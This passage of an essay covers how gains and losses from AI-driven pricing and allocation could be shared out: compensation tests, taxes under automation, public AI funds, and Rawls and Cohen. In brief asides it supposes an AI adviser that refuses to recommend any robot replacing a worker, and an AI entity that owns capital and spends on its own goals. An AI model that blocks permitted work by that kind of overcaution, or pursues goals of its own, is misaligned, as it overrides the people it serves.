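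Even in an emergency, a lower price can do little for the people it is meant to help. Suppose a shop bought the two fans for $4 each and can sell them for $10. The rich buyer with high need gains 10 units, the other rich buyer breaks even, and the shop makes $12. If the shop's AI system charges $4 instead, three people want a fan and each has a two-thirds chance of getting one. Buyers gain 17.3 units on average, but only 2.7 of those go to a poor person, and the poorest bidder still can't afford a fan. The lower price increases total welfare only if a dollar is worth less to the shop's owner than about 61 cents is to a rich buyer.

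The owner could do better by giving one fan to a clinic for a patient who needs it badly and can't pay, and selling the other for $10. The patient gains 20 units, the rich buyer with high need gains 10, and the shop still makes $2. That raises the total from 22 to 32 if the owner's dollars count the same as a rich buyer's. The clinic's staff know who is ill, so the shop's pricing system doesn't have to infer it.

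## Whether the losers are in fact compensated

Selling the two fans, rather than giving them to the people who need them most, does more good only if enough of the money reaches the poor. Likewise, Ben is better off without the apartment only if someone pays him. The welfare economists who introduced hypothetical compensation deliberately left it to politics to decide whether the losers are paid.

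Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the test in 1939. Lionel Robbins had argued that economists have no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. That seemed to stop them from recommending almost any policy, since nearly every policy hurts someone. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of its grain tariffs in 1846, which made bread cheaper and cost landlords rent. Those who gained could have compensated the landlords and still been better off, so Kaldor thought economists could recommend the repeal and treat whether to compensate them as a political question.

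Losers gain nothing from compensation that is never paid. The economist Amartya Sen later turned this complaint into a dilemma. If the winners pay, everyone gains and the compensation test is unnecessary. If they don't, the fact that they could have paid is no comfort to the losers, who may be among the poorest people in society.

Hicks hoped that gains and losses would even out over many decisions. Suppose AI systems make ten allocations between Ana and Ben, and each time one of them values the good at $3,000 and the other at $1,200. If each is the higher bidder five times, giving every good to the higher bidder leaves both with $15,000 worth of goods, compared with $10,500 on average from a lottery. But Ana is richer, so she will probably be the higher bidder most of the time. If she is the higher bidder all ten times, Ben gets nothing, while a lottery would have given him $6,000 worth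 of goods on average.

Ben's break-even point, a 60 percent chance of receiving the $2,000, is also based on a single apartment. If a legislature refuses to fund transfers, Ben gets nothing for any of his losses, so the risks don't average out. Suppose a dollar matters half as much to Ben when he has twice as much money. With his income of $25,000, he would want a 61 percent chance of payment for one apartment, but about 67 percent if ten such losses depended on the same vote.

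### What voters will pay for

Liscow attributes the missing transfers to people keeping policies in separate "silos". They judge housing, transport and tax by different standards of fairness, and they don't treat a loss in one area as a reason for a gain in another. In the tax silo, many people care about desert, the idea that people have a moral claim to what they earn. Liscow cites a survey in which 80 percent of Americans agreed that people deserve to keep the money they earn. In an experiment by Matthew Weinzierl, respondents set taxes for two people with arbitrarily assigned incomes. Taxing the richer person more couldn't discourage work, but 75 percent still chose not to make the two equally well off.

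Liscow also estimates how far US taxes fall short by working out the welfare weights they imply, much as an auditor can for an AI system. US taxes and transfers imply that a dollar is worth about 1.5 times as much to someone who earns $14,000 as to someone who earns $179,000. When people insure themselves against bad luck, they act as if a dollar would be worth about 13 times as much to them at the lower income as at the higher one. Liscow concludes that the tax code gives poor people only about a ninth of the weight that people's own behaviour implies.

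Many would reject this comparison's assumption that voters should treat a stranger's poverty as they would treat their own. But an AI system that used the tax code's weights to allocate housing would give the apartment to Ana and leave Ben with nothing. Ben gets it only if his dollars count more than 2.5 times as much as hers, and the tax code doesn't give them that much weight.

The most direct evidence on necessities comes from Liscow and Pershing (2022), in *Why Is So Much Redistribution In-Kind and Not in Cash?* They asked a demographically representative sample of Americans about a $2,000 transfer to poor people, which recipients could spend either on anything or only on healthcare, food and housing. Once respondents had seen both versions, support for the restricted one was 29 percentage points higher.

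Liscow's 2020 registry entry for the experiment gives a planned sample of 2,500 and dates in April 2020, early in the pandemic, when opinions about aid may have been unusual. Liscow registered it four months after the survey ended, so the researchers could have chosen their analysis after seeing the answers, but this is a minor worry because the gap is 29 points.

The main reason people gave for preferring in-kind aid was paternalism, the belief that poor people would spend cash on the wrong things. Explaining the value of choice increased support for cash but didn't reverse the overall preference for in-kind aid. Poor respondents preferred cash, as economists would expect. But the general public was willing to support a larger transfer in kind than in cash, and poor respondents seemed to prefer the larger in-kind transfer to the smaller cash one. If voters would grant Ben $2,000 towards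 his rent but only $1,000 in cash, he may reasonably prefer the help with rent.

In *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025) tested this preference with real aid. Members of the public could impose six monthly grocery deliveries on a food-stamp recipient, or let the recipient choose between the groceries and gift cards for other goods. When the cards were worth as much as the food cost, about 52 percent imposed the food. Nutrition mattered little, since people behaved almost identically when the basket was healthier. According to the researchers' model, the most important motive was a dislike of letting recipients choose.

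The participants also overestimated, by more than half, how much recipients valued the food. According to the model, correcting this mistake would reduce the share who imposed the food to about 29 percent. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that their results don't fit Tobin's specific egalitarianism. A government that offers aid in kind to win votes may therefore be catering to voters who misunderstand what poor people want.

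Voters do not always dislike using the tax system, either. Clarke and Fox (2015) used a Google survey that asked each person a single question. Of 632 people, 24 percent supported paying every family $1,000 in cash to help with rent. Of 567 others, 34 percent supported an equivalent policy that cut every family's taxes by $1,000 for the same purpose, with cash for families that owed less. The gap was similar for aid to disabled people.

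Zacher, in *What Forms of Redistribution Do Americans Want?*, found that most Americans supported a wide range of redistributive policies as long as the wealthy paid or people couldn't see the cost. In an experiment by Stantcheva, videos explaining how taxes redistribute significantly increased support for more progressive taxes.

Liscow's case for redistributing outside the tax system is therefore plausible, but it mostly concerns public programmes. Taxes would have to fund the $2,000 for necessities, so supporters of the institutional design could give Ben housing instead of cash. None of these surveys included a question about whether a private company's software should charge richer customers more, and someone who thinks Ana deserves her salary may also think she deserves what it buys.

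Liscow's argument bears more directly on AI systems that work for public bodies. Under US transport guidance from 2016, an hour saved is worth $25 for bus passengers and $63 for air travellers, because air travellers earn more. A planning system that used these figures would value one hour saved at an airport as much as two and a half hours saved on buses. The transport department could value everyone's time equally without changing the tax code.

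### Workers who lost to Chinese imports

US trade with China is a good test of whether the losers are compensated. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compares US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, some of which specialised in goods that China began to export in bulk and others of which were barely exposed. Because a rise in imports could also reflect stronger American demand, the paper uses China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part that came from China's growing capacity.

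The table shows their estimates of what another $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker did to an area, compared with less exposed areas.

| Item | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Wage income per working-age adult | −$549 |
| All government transfers per resident | +$58 |
| Disability benefits per resident (part of the $58) | +$8 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance per resident (part of the $58) | +$0.23 |

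Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme meant for these workers, paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits, but it provided less than half a percent of the additional transfers. Working-age adults make up roughly two thirds of the population, so $58 per resident is about $90 per working-age adult. The transfers therefore replaced about a sixth of the lost wages.

This fraction leaves out the lower taxes people pay when their wages fall and the cheaper goods that benefited people everywhere. But these are unlikely to close the gap for someone who lost a factory job. Much of the help also came through programmes for people who had stopped working. In an early draft of the study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that the waste from the additional benefit claims was of the same order of magnitude as American consumers' gains from the trade.

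The losses also lasted. Chinese import competition stopped growing around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that incomes and employment rates in exposed areas were still depressed in 2019. A follow-up from Equitable Growth (2025), a research organisation, used annual Census records to track individual workers. Exposed areas eventually regained the jobs they had lost, but the new jobs went mainly to young adults and immigrants entering service work. Former factory workers never fully recovered their earnings, a loss that measures of the area's recovery alone would not have shown.

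Retraining seems to have helped the people who got it. Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications happened to go to stricter officials with those whose applications went to more lenient ones, and estimated in 2018 that the programme raised a worker's total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. Congress nevertheless let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in 2022.

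### When the money arrived

American tobacco farmers did much better. For decades the government had limited how much tobacco could be sold, and the quotas that gave farms the right to sell it were valuable. When Congress abolished the system in 2004, it paid quota owners $7 a pound and growers $3 a pound over ten years. The government collected the money, about $10 billion in total, from tobacco manufacturers and importers. The payments depended on past quotas and production, so they were close to lump-sum transfers.

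The government already had records of who held the quotas, and the farmers were concentrated in a few states whose politicians could bargain for them. Ben has neither advantage. If an AI system gives apartments to the highest bidders, nobody has a list of the people who would have got one under a different rule.

Compensation can also reach a much larger group. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three quarters of eligible workers could receive more than their former pay. The supplement expired after four months. The pandemic's losses were sudden and visible, and few people blamed the workers. By contrast, losses from AI pricing and bargaining may be small and scattered, and the people who bear them may not notice, as in Project Deal.

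### Whether taxes respond to inequality

Alex Raskolnikov examined changes in US trade, immigration and other policies since about 1990 and found few measures aimed at compensating the losers. Weisbach replies in *Redistribution with Political Constraints* that the case for redistributing only through taxes requires the tax system to respond to overall inequality, not to repay each loss separately. Suppose one legal change moves $100 from rich to poor and another moves $70 back. A single tax change can offset the net $30, and it need not happen immediately.

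By that standard, the US record looks much better. Congress passed 62 major income tax laws between 1980 and 2019, and legislators nearly always had estimates of who would gain and lose. Weisbach also uses estimates by Gerald Auten and David Splinter of how much real income per person grew between 1979 and 2014.

| Income measure | Average | Bottom half | Top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before taxes and transfers | 71% | 27% | 157% |
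| After taxes and transfers | 71% | 59% | 105% |

By these figures, the bottom half's share of income fell by about 26 percent before taxes and transfers but only about 7 percent after them, so taxes and transfers offset nearly three quarters of the decline. Economists disagree about how much taxes on the very rich changed, but every study that Weisbach and a co-author examined found that transfers to people at the bottom rose substantially.

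Weisbach concedes that nobody can prove the tax system responded as much as the argument requires. Inequality also rose for reasons unrelated to legal rules, such as new technology, and the data aren't enough to separate the causes. Congress passes tax laws often, which shows that it can change taxes easily, but some of those laws cut taxes for the rich. A growing share of aid to the poor comes as healthcare, which, as Liscow points out, may cost far more than recipients would pay for it.

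If taxes and transfers offset a sixth of Ben's $1,200 loss, the share in the China study, he would get $200. If they offset three quarters, the share in the national figures, he would get $900. He would prefer the apartment in either case. But for a decision-maker who counts his dollars triple, giving Ana the apartment is the better choice if at least $300 reaches him. The national share meets that condition, but the China share doesn't.

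The national figure is probably the better guide for Ben, because he is poor. Transfers to low earners reach him whether or not anyone knows that he lost an apartment. A factory worker whose pay falls from $60,000 to $35,000 may get very little from the same programmes, because they depend on what people have now rather than what they have lost. So the institutional design can work reasonably well for people who were already poor and still fail people who lose a middle income.

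Weisbach also argues that even if taxes respond too little, other rules are a poor substitute, partly because opposing rules cancel out but still create waste. If 55 rules favour the poor and 45 favour the rich, the net effect is that of ten rules, though all hundred create waste.

Using a rule to redistribute can also mean weakening a valuable protection. The best available estimates suggest that US air-pollution rules have enormous benefits, but that their costs are higher relative to their benefits for poor households than for rich ones. Using these rules to reduce inequality would therefore mean allowing dirtier air. An AI system that gave extra weight to poor people's costs could likewise recommend weakening valuable protections, although a government could instead keep the air clean and compensate poor households.

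Compensating the people who lose from a rule requires knowing who actually bears its cost. A requirement to improve rental housing might help tenants or just raise their rents. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation employs 27 economists to help answer such questions about taxes, and courts have nothing comparable. AI developers are better placed than judges in one respect, because a pricing system can record what each customer pays and test alternatives. But those records won't show whether the firm covered the cost of a discount by cutting its cleaners' pay.

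These are good reasons not to make private AI systems a general substitute for taxes. They apply less to a housing benefit, because a legislature can decide its size and who pays for it. Weisbach also doubts Liscow's evidence of public support for equality. One poll that Liscow cites seems to have asked whether the economic system unfairly favours powerful interests, and someone could agree with that without wanting more redistribution. The experiment on necessities is stronger evidence, but it concerns a public transfer.

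### Effects on support for public redistribution

Fairness rules in AI systems might also change what governments do. Suppose AI systems give Ben discounts worth $1,200 a year, and the legislature responds by cutting his housing benefit by $1,200. He gains nothing, and any waste caused by the discounts remains. Lee Fennell and Richard McAdams favour some redistribution through legal rules, but they urge courts to be careful because the tax system might offset it.

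Governments are unlikely to precisely offset the discounts AI systems give the poor, because official estimates of inequality measure income and don't show which customers got a discount. Public opinion may matter more, because people who hear that AI systems already help the poor may see less need for taxes and benefits.

Some evidence for this concern comes from climate policy. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported in 2019 that support for a carbon tax fell when people could also choose a policy that enrolled households in green electricity by default. The default would have done much less than the tax, and support fell less when people were told this. Discounts from AI systems could similarly seem to solve more of the problem than they do.

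Liscow's theory suggests the opposite. If people judge each policy separately, a discount on rent shouldn't make them less willing to fund benefits. In an experiment he cites, people supported more total taxation when it was split between an income tax and a payroll tax than when there was only one tax. If people also don't count discounts and benefits together, fairness rules could increase total redistribution.

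Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued in 1998 that countries that gave benefits only to the poor redistributed less, because the middle class had little reason to support those benefits. Later studies found a weaker relationship. People like Ana, who would pay for the discounts and never receive one, might resent an AI rule that helps only low earners.

All this evidence is indirect, and it doesn't establish whether fairness rules in AI systems would strengthen or weaken support for public redistribution. Researchers could test this directly at low cost by telling a random half of survey respondents that AI systems give discounts to low earners, then asking everyone how much housing benefit the government should pay. They should also ask again months later, because people might come to take the discounts for granted.

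## Whether taxes and transfers can cope with advanced AI

The American record on compensation comes from an economy in which most income is wages. In 2024, personal income and payroll taxes, which fall mainly on pay, brought in more than four fifths of US federal revenue. If AI systems take over much of the work, more national income will go to the people who own them. A tax system built around wages would then collect a smaller share of it just as more people needed help.

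### How much a tax on wages can raise

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most a government could collect from wages. Let s be labour's share of total income, and suppose people work ε percent less when their take-home pay falls by 1 percent. In a simple model with a fixed stock of machines, the tax rate that raises the most money is 1/(1 + εs), and it collects a share s/(1 + εs) of output. The table uses ε = 0.5.

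| Labour's share of income | Revenue from a 30 percent wage tax | Rate that raises the most | Most that wage taxes can raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18% of output | 77% | 46% of output |
| 40% | 12% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 6% | 91% | 18% |
| 10% | 3% | 95% | 10% |

US governments at all levels collect about 25 percent of output. In this model, once labour's share fell below about 29 percent, no tax on wages could raise that much.

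Revenue could still stay the same in dollars. If labour's share of income fell from 60 to 20 percent while output tripled, total wages would not change, and neither would the revenue from a 30 percent tax on them. The government could keep paying today's benefits to today's recipients, but it would struggle to support many more people or to raise benefits in line with machine owners' incomes.

Labour's share is far from certain to fall that much. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that workers displaced by AI are unlikely to leave the labour market for good. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports no evidence of widespread AI-driven disruption to the labour market as of July 2026.

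Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why earlier machines didn't eliminate wages. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. So when rich people bought more machines, each machine earned less and each worker became more valuable, and capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between 20 and 40 percent. But if robots can swing the hammers, owners can keep adding both robots and hammers, and Trammell and Patel expect that almost all income will eventually go to owners.

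Ownership is very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

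### Why capital is hard to tax

Governments could tax the owners of capital, but owners can shift their investment to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has $100 million in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax on capital. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are and reinvests the earnings from both countries in the one with the lower tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country takes more than eight years to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. If capital earns 100 percent a year, as it might in a very fast-growing automated economy, this takes less than a year.

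Trammell and Patel add that factories which don't need skilled workers could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space. They conclude that a progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Taxing land and other natural resources wouldn't drive them abroad, but they account for no more than about 5 percent of income.

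In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes both that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global capital tax is the only remedy. People may keep paying extra for human teachers, nurses or musicians, which would leave some wages to tax. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. An important one here is that human law will still decide who owns the machines, because the choice of tax hardly matters if it doesn't.

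### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax because people move less readily than money. Suppose Ana lives off her shares and buys $400,000 of goods a year, while Ben buys $20,000. A 25 percent consumption tax collects $100,000 from her and $5,000 from him. If the state returns the revenue in equal payments of $52,500, the net effect is to transfer $47,500 from Ana to Ben.

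This tax does not discourage saving the way a tax on investment returns does. With $100, Ana can buy $80 of goods today and pay $20 in tax. If she invests the $100 at 5 percent for a year, she can buy $84 of goods and pay $21 in tax, so she still gets 5 percent more for waiting. A 20 percent tax on her investment return would cut that to 4 percent. This result requires a constant tax rate, because otherwise rich people will try to spend when the rate is low.

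In theory, full automation would strengthen the case for leaving distributive fairness to institutions. Redistribution discourages work today because the state can't observe people's earning power and taxes their earnings instead. This would no longer matter if nobody earned a wage. A rule that gives Ben an apartment wouldn't discourage work either, but it would still keep the apartment from Ana, who values it more. A consumption tax could fund a payment to Ben without discouraging work, and Ana could have the apartment.

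In practice, people would avoid a consumption tax by smuggling, buying on the black market or doing more things for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect governments to tax goods at different rates, depending on how easily people can avoid the tax. Replacing all US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent, before any increase in benefits. In January 2026, Trammell and Patel added a note accepting that, in a simple automated economy, an equal payment to everyone funded by a flat consumption tax avoids the waste that taxes usually cause. But they pointed out that this policy would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated, which matters if wealth buys political power.

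Consumption taxes also fail if very little output goes to human consumers. Korinek and Lockwood model an AI entity that owns all the capital and spends part of its output on its own goals. The government then has to tax the capital directly, weighing revenue now against letting the capital grow. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent a year. It rises to about 11 percent if capital grows quickly and people are less willing to postpone consumption. The model assumes that the AI entity would pay the tax.

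### Taxes on robots and computing

Many politicians would rather tax AI itself. Korinek and Lockwood support taxing tokens, the small units of text that language models process, when consumers use them. They oppose taxing business use while people still consume most of what the economy produces. If a hospital has to pay tax on the AI that reads its scans, it may choose a slower and more expensive method. Taxes on computer chips and robots have the same drawback. Korinek sits unpaid on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The disclosure published with his and Lockwood's paper states that Anthropic had no input into the paper.

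A tax on automation can also protect workers' pay. In a 2023 paper, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning asked whether a government that already has a flexible income tax should also tax robots. Such a tax can help because it raises the pay of workers who compete with robots, which narrows the wage gap before the income tax applies. Using estimates of how industrial robots had affected American wages, they found that the best tax rate was between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They also showed that the best rate could fall as automation spread, even if inequality was rising.

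João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles reached a similar conclusion in 2022 with a model in which young people choose between routine and non-routine work. Older routine workers can no longer switch, and the income tax can't treat them differently from others with the same earnings. They conclude that the government should therefore tax robots until those workers retire. After that the best rate is zero, because younger workers took automation into account when they chose their occupations.

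Both results assume that most people still work, so they have little bearing on full automation. But they are a useful check on how far an AI system should go to protect jobs. Costinot and Werning's tax on a $100,000 robot would be $1,000 to $3,700. An AI adviser that refused to recommend any robot that replaced a worker would have the effect of a prohibitive tax.

### Losers in other countries

Suppose a Californian company's AI agents take over the work of a call centre in Manila. The company's profits and its shareholders' spending are mostly in the United States, where the government can tax them. The people who lost their jobs are in the Philippines, whose government can tax what its residents spend on AI services but not what the shareholders spend in the United States. No institution that can tax the company and its shareholders has a duty to compensate the workers. The European Union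 moves some money from richer members to poorer ones, but it has no global equivalent.

This could become a bigger problem if AI replaces labour. Poor countries have often grown quickly by combining imported machinery with cheap workers. Trammell and Patel argue that this catch-up growth would slow or end, leaving countries' incomes roughly proportional to the capital they started with. Cooperation on tax would help, but it is fragile. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15 percent minimum tax for large companies, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions. Even if the minimum tax had applied to all large companies, it would have let governments keep more revenue without sending any to poorer countries such as the Philippines.

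The institutional design therefore has no working global version, which leaves more room for AI companies to act. A company could charge less for its AI in poorer countries, as drug companies do for some medicines. This discount would create almost no implicit tax, because it depends on the customer's country rather than their income. It may also be efficient, since serving another customer costs little and many people in those countries wouldn't buy at the full price. But it is a poor substitute for compensation, because taking $15 off a chatbot subscription does little for someone in Manila who has lost a job that paid $400 a month.

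### Whether governments would still want to share

Even a government that could tax those who gain most from AI might stop wanting to. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the intelligence curse in a 2025 series of essays. They compare it with the resource curse, in which governments funded by oil have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. A government funded by AI would be in a similar position, as would companies that no longer needed employees.

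*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to culture as well as the economy and the state. These systems serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and creators. If AI replaces people in those roles, the systems can drift away from human interests and reinforce each other, as when AI companies use their profits to shape the law. This can happen without any AI rebelling. Each AI could faithfully serve its user while the institutions meant to correct the distribution weaken, so the argument is especially awkward for supporters of the institutional design.

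Pensioners are a good counterexample. Most of them don't work, yet Social Security and Medicare take up about a third of US federal spending. Politicians are afraid of losing their votes. But pensioners also paid taxes when they worked, and their children would otherwise have to support them. People who had never worked might get less sympathy.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it built up a large public fund from the revenue. Its example suggests that countries should secure people's claims on AI income while workers still have bargaining power.

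Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to preserve incentives to work, and voters who think people deserve their wages may feel differently about inherited robots. Trammell and Patel also suggest that ordinary people could keep some power because technology would let them do great damage. This is much less reassuring, because a government might respond by watching its citizens more closely and, as they acknowledge, a robotic army would make revolts easier to suppress.

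Building fairness into the AI has the same problem, because a company or government that no longer cared about Ben could delete a fairness rule at least as easily as it could cut his benefits.

### What governments and companies have proposed

American politicians and AI companies have proposed several ways to share the gains from AI. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) covers two of the main Senate bills, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes one from the House. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, OpenAI's chief executive has proposed a much smaller public stake than the one proposed in the Senate. Knight (2026), in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*, reports the proposal closest to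 a basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone without conditions.

| Proposal | Who proposed it | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Senator Bernie Sanders, June 2026 | AI companies with sales above $200 million a year hand over half their shares |
| Smaller public stake | Sam Altman of OpenAI, reported July 2026 | OpenAI puts 5 percent of its shares in a US fund |
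| Tax on AI use | Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs, August 2026 | Companies pay 2 percent of the value of tokens or 3 percent of AI revenue, whichever is more, and the rates rise with unemployment |
| AI Horizon Fund | Senator Mark Kelly, September 2026 | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits pay for job programmes and higher unemployment benefits |
| AI dividend | James Talarico, candidate for the Senate in Texas, September 2026 | Citizens receive a share of AI companies' profits |
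| Windfall clause | Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020 | A company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits |

Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these. The Sanders and Kelly bills had no co-sponsors in late September, and any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, but *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) describes plans that concern energy prices and product liability rather than redistribution. President Trump has spoken favourably of making the public partners in AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Congressional Research Service found that the administration had published no details as of July. Britain launched a £500 million public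 fund for AI start-ups in 2026, but its purpose is to reduce dependence on foreign AI, not to pay citizens.

The Sanders plan is by far the largest. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) gives the fund's estimated value as $7 trillion. Paying out 5 percent a year would provide about $350 billion, or $1,000 a year for each American. A basic income of $1,000 a month would need a fund twelve times as large. Altman's proposal is much smaller. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent share would be worth $50 billion, and the same payout rate would give each American about $7 a year.

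Korinek and Lockwood like public shareholdings because the shares act as insurance. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little, but fewer people need help. If AI replaces many workers, the shares should pay more just as wage taxes bring in less. Seizing half of a company's shares, unlike buying them, may make investors fear that the government will do it again. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional.

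A government that owns AI companies may also be slower to regulate them. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want public stakes partly as insurance against regulation. Public ownership could also make the intelligence curse more likely by giving the state an income that doesn't depend on workers. Paying the money directly to citizens reduces that danger. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians who try to cut it face angry voters.

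Unlike the other taxes, the House bill's tax has rates that rise automatically with unemployment, so Ben wouldn't have to wait for a new vote after he lost his job. Its weakness, on Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning, is that it would tax business use as well as consumer use.

Kelly's tax on excess profits comes closer to what economists recommend, because taxing profits beyond what was needed to attract the investment doesn't discourage investment. But these excess profits are hard to identify. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into each of ten start-ups, nine fail, and one returns $200 million. A tax official who looks only at the winner sees a profit of $190 million and might take 90 percent of it. The investor is left with $29 million after investing $100 million, and probably won't fund another ten.

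AI companies say they support sharing the gains. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic and OpenAI have published policy frameworks that discuss broadly shared prosperity. But companies can abandon voluntary promises. In 2019, OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limit in a 2025 restructuring that left the nonprofit with about 26 percent of the company. To bind a company, a windfall clause would need to be a contract that outsiders could enforce.

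### If growth makes transfers cheap

All these problems seem smaller if AI makes the economy grow very fast. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a cycle in which AI raises output, governments collect more revenue, and better public services raise output further.

Suppose Ana earns $90,000 and Ben earns $25,000. Ben then loses his job to AI, and all the income goes to Ana. The table shows how heavily the state would have to tax Ana to replace Ben's pay, and how much Ben would need to receive to keep his old share of their combined income.

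| Combined income | Tax on Ana that pays Ben $25,000 | Payment that keeps Ben's old share |
|---|---|---|
| $115,000 (no growth) | 22% | $25,000 |
| $230,000 | 11% | $50,000 |
| $575,000 | 4.3% | $125,000 |
| $1,150,000 | 2.2% | $250,000 |

If income grew tenfold, a 5 percent tax would give Ben $57,500, more than twice his old pay, and leave Ana with over $1 million. Even voters who strongly dislike redistribution might accept that. Income would take about 24 years to grow tenfold at 10 percent a year, and over a century at 2 percent. So Ben might still need a lot of help in the first few years.

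Ben's money would also buy more of some things than others. AI could make medicine, software and food cheaper, but it can't create more apartments with a view of the same park. If Ana's bid for the apartment rose in line with her income, from $3,000 to more than $30,000, Ben could be twice as rich as before and still be less likely to get it. Rules for allocating fixed goods might therefore matter more in a rich economy, even as cash meets most other needs.

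History gives some reason for optimism about redistribution within countries. As rich countries grew richer during the twentieth century, their social spending rose from a few percent of output to around a fifth, although their governments needed workers throughout that time. The record across borders is much worse. Rich countries' aid to poor ones fell from about half a percent of national income in the early 1960s to about a third of a percent in 2024, even though the donors became several times richer.

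## Whether justice binds institutions only or agents too

If the government never sends Ben his $2,000, Ana could still pay him herself. Philosophers disagree about whether justice requires this of her or only requires her to obey fair laws and pay her taxes. An AI system that acts for Ana might have the same duties as she does, or the same freedom not to pay Ben.

### Why Rawls started with institutions

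John Rawls held that principles of distributive justice apply to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political, legal and economic institutions treated as one system. *The Basic Structure as Subject* (Rawls 1978) includes the constitution, property law, the organisation of the economy and the family in this structure. His difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. It resembles the maximin rule, but it compares people's prospects over a whole life rather than their gains from a single good, such as an apartment.

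Rawls made society's major institutions the primary subject of justice partly because they affect people deeply. Schools and inheritance law influence what people can earn, and even what they hope for, before they make any choices of their own.

Fair transactions can also add up to an unfair result that nobody planned. In Project Deal, people barely noticed that the stronger model gained about $2.50 per deal. If Ana's agent gained that much on 1,000 deals a year, she would be $50,000 ahead after 20 years. Each person she traded with would see only their own loss of a few dollars. Rawls used the term "background justice" for the conditions that keep such transactions fair over time, and he thought only institutions could maintain them.

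Finally, this division of labour leaves people like Ana free to choose a job or support their families without working out how each decision affects the worst off. Cheng (2020), in a doctoral thesis, quotes Rawls's remark that people can pursue their own aims "secure in the knowledge that elsewhere in the social system" other rules are preserving background justice.

None of this commits Rawls to the institutional design. In later work he criticised welfare states that let a few people own most of the wealth and then top up the incomes of the poor. He preferred to spread property and education widely from the start.

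A developer also cannot cite Rawls to justify putting maximin into a marina's booking system. The economist John Harsanyi objected that maximin gives absurd results in everyday cases. Rawls replied in 1978 that he never proposed it as a basis for morality, only as one principle among several for the basic structure.

### Cohen on people who hold out for more

In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), G. A. Cohen accepted the difference principle but thought it justified much less inequality than Rawls supposed. His example was the 1988 British budget, which cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. One defence of the cut was that talented people would produce more and the poor would benefit. Cohen didn't dispute this prediction, but he asked whether the argument would still justify the cut if the talented people made it themselves.

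Cohen compared the incentives argument for inequality with an argument for paying a kidnapper. Children should be with their parents, and this kidnapper will return the child only for money, so the parents should pay. That may be good advice from a friend, but the kidnapper should be ashamed to give it, because the child won't otherwise come home only because of his own choice. Cohen acknowledged major differences between withholding a child and withholding work, but he thought the arguments shared this structure. He proposed an interpersonal test, which an argument for a policy passes only if it would still justify the policy when any member of society put it to any other.

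In the earlier tax example, the state wanted to move $20,000 from Ana to Ben but could move only $10,000, because she would have cut her hours if it took more. To pass Cohen's test, Ana would have to tell Ben that he can't have the second $10,000 because she would work less if he got it. If she also believes that inequality is acceptable only when the worst off need it, her position is awkward because her own choice creates that need.

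Ana may have a good answer to Cohen. He did not object to extra pay for particularly unpleasant work, and he accepted that people may pursue their own interests within reason. In the example, Ana values her free time at $45 an hour, so full-time work is a burden to her. Cohen's argument is more persuasive against someone who would happily do the job for less.

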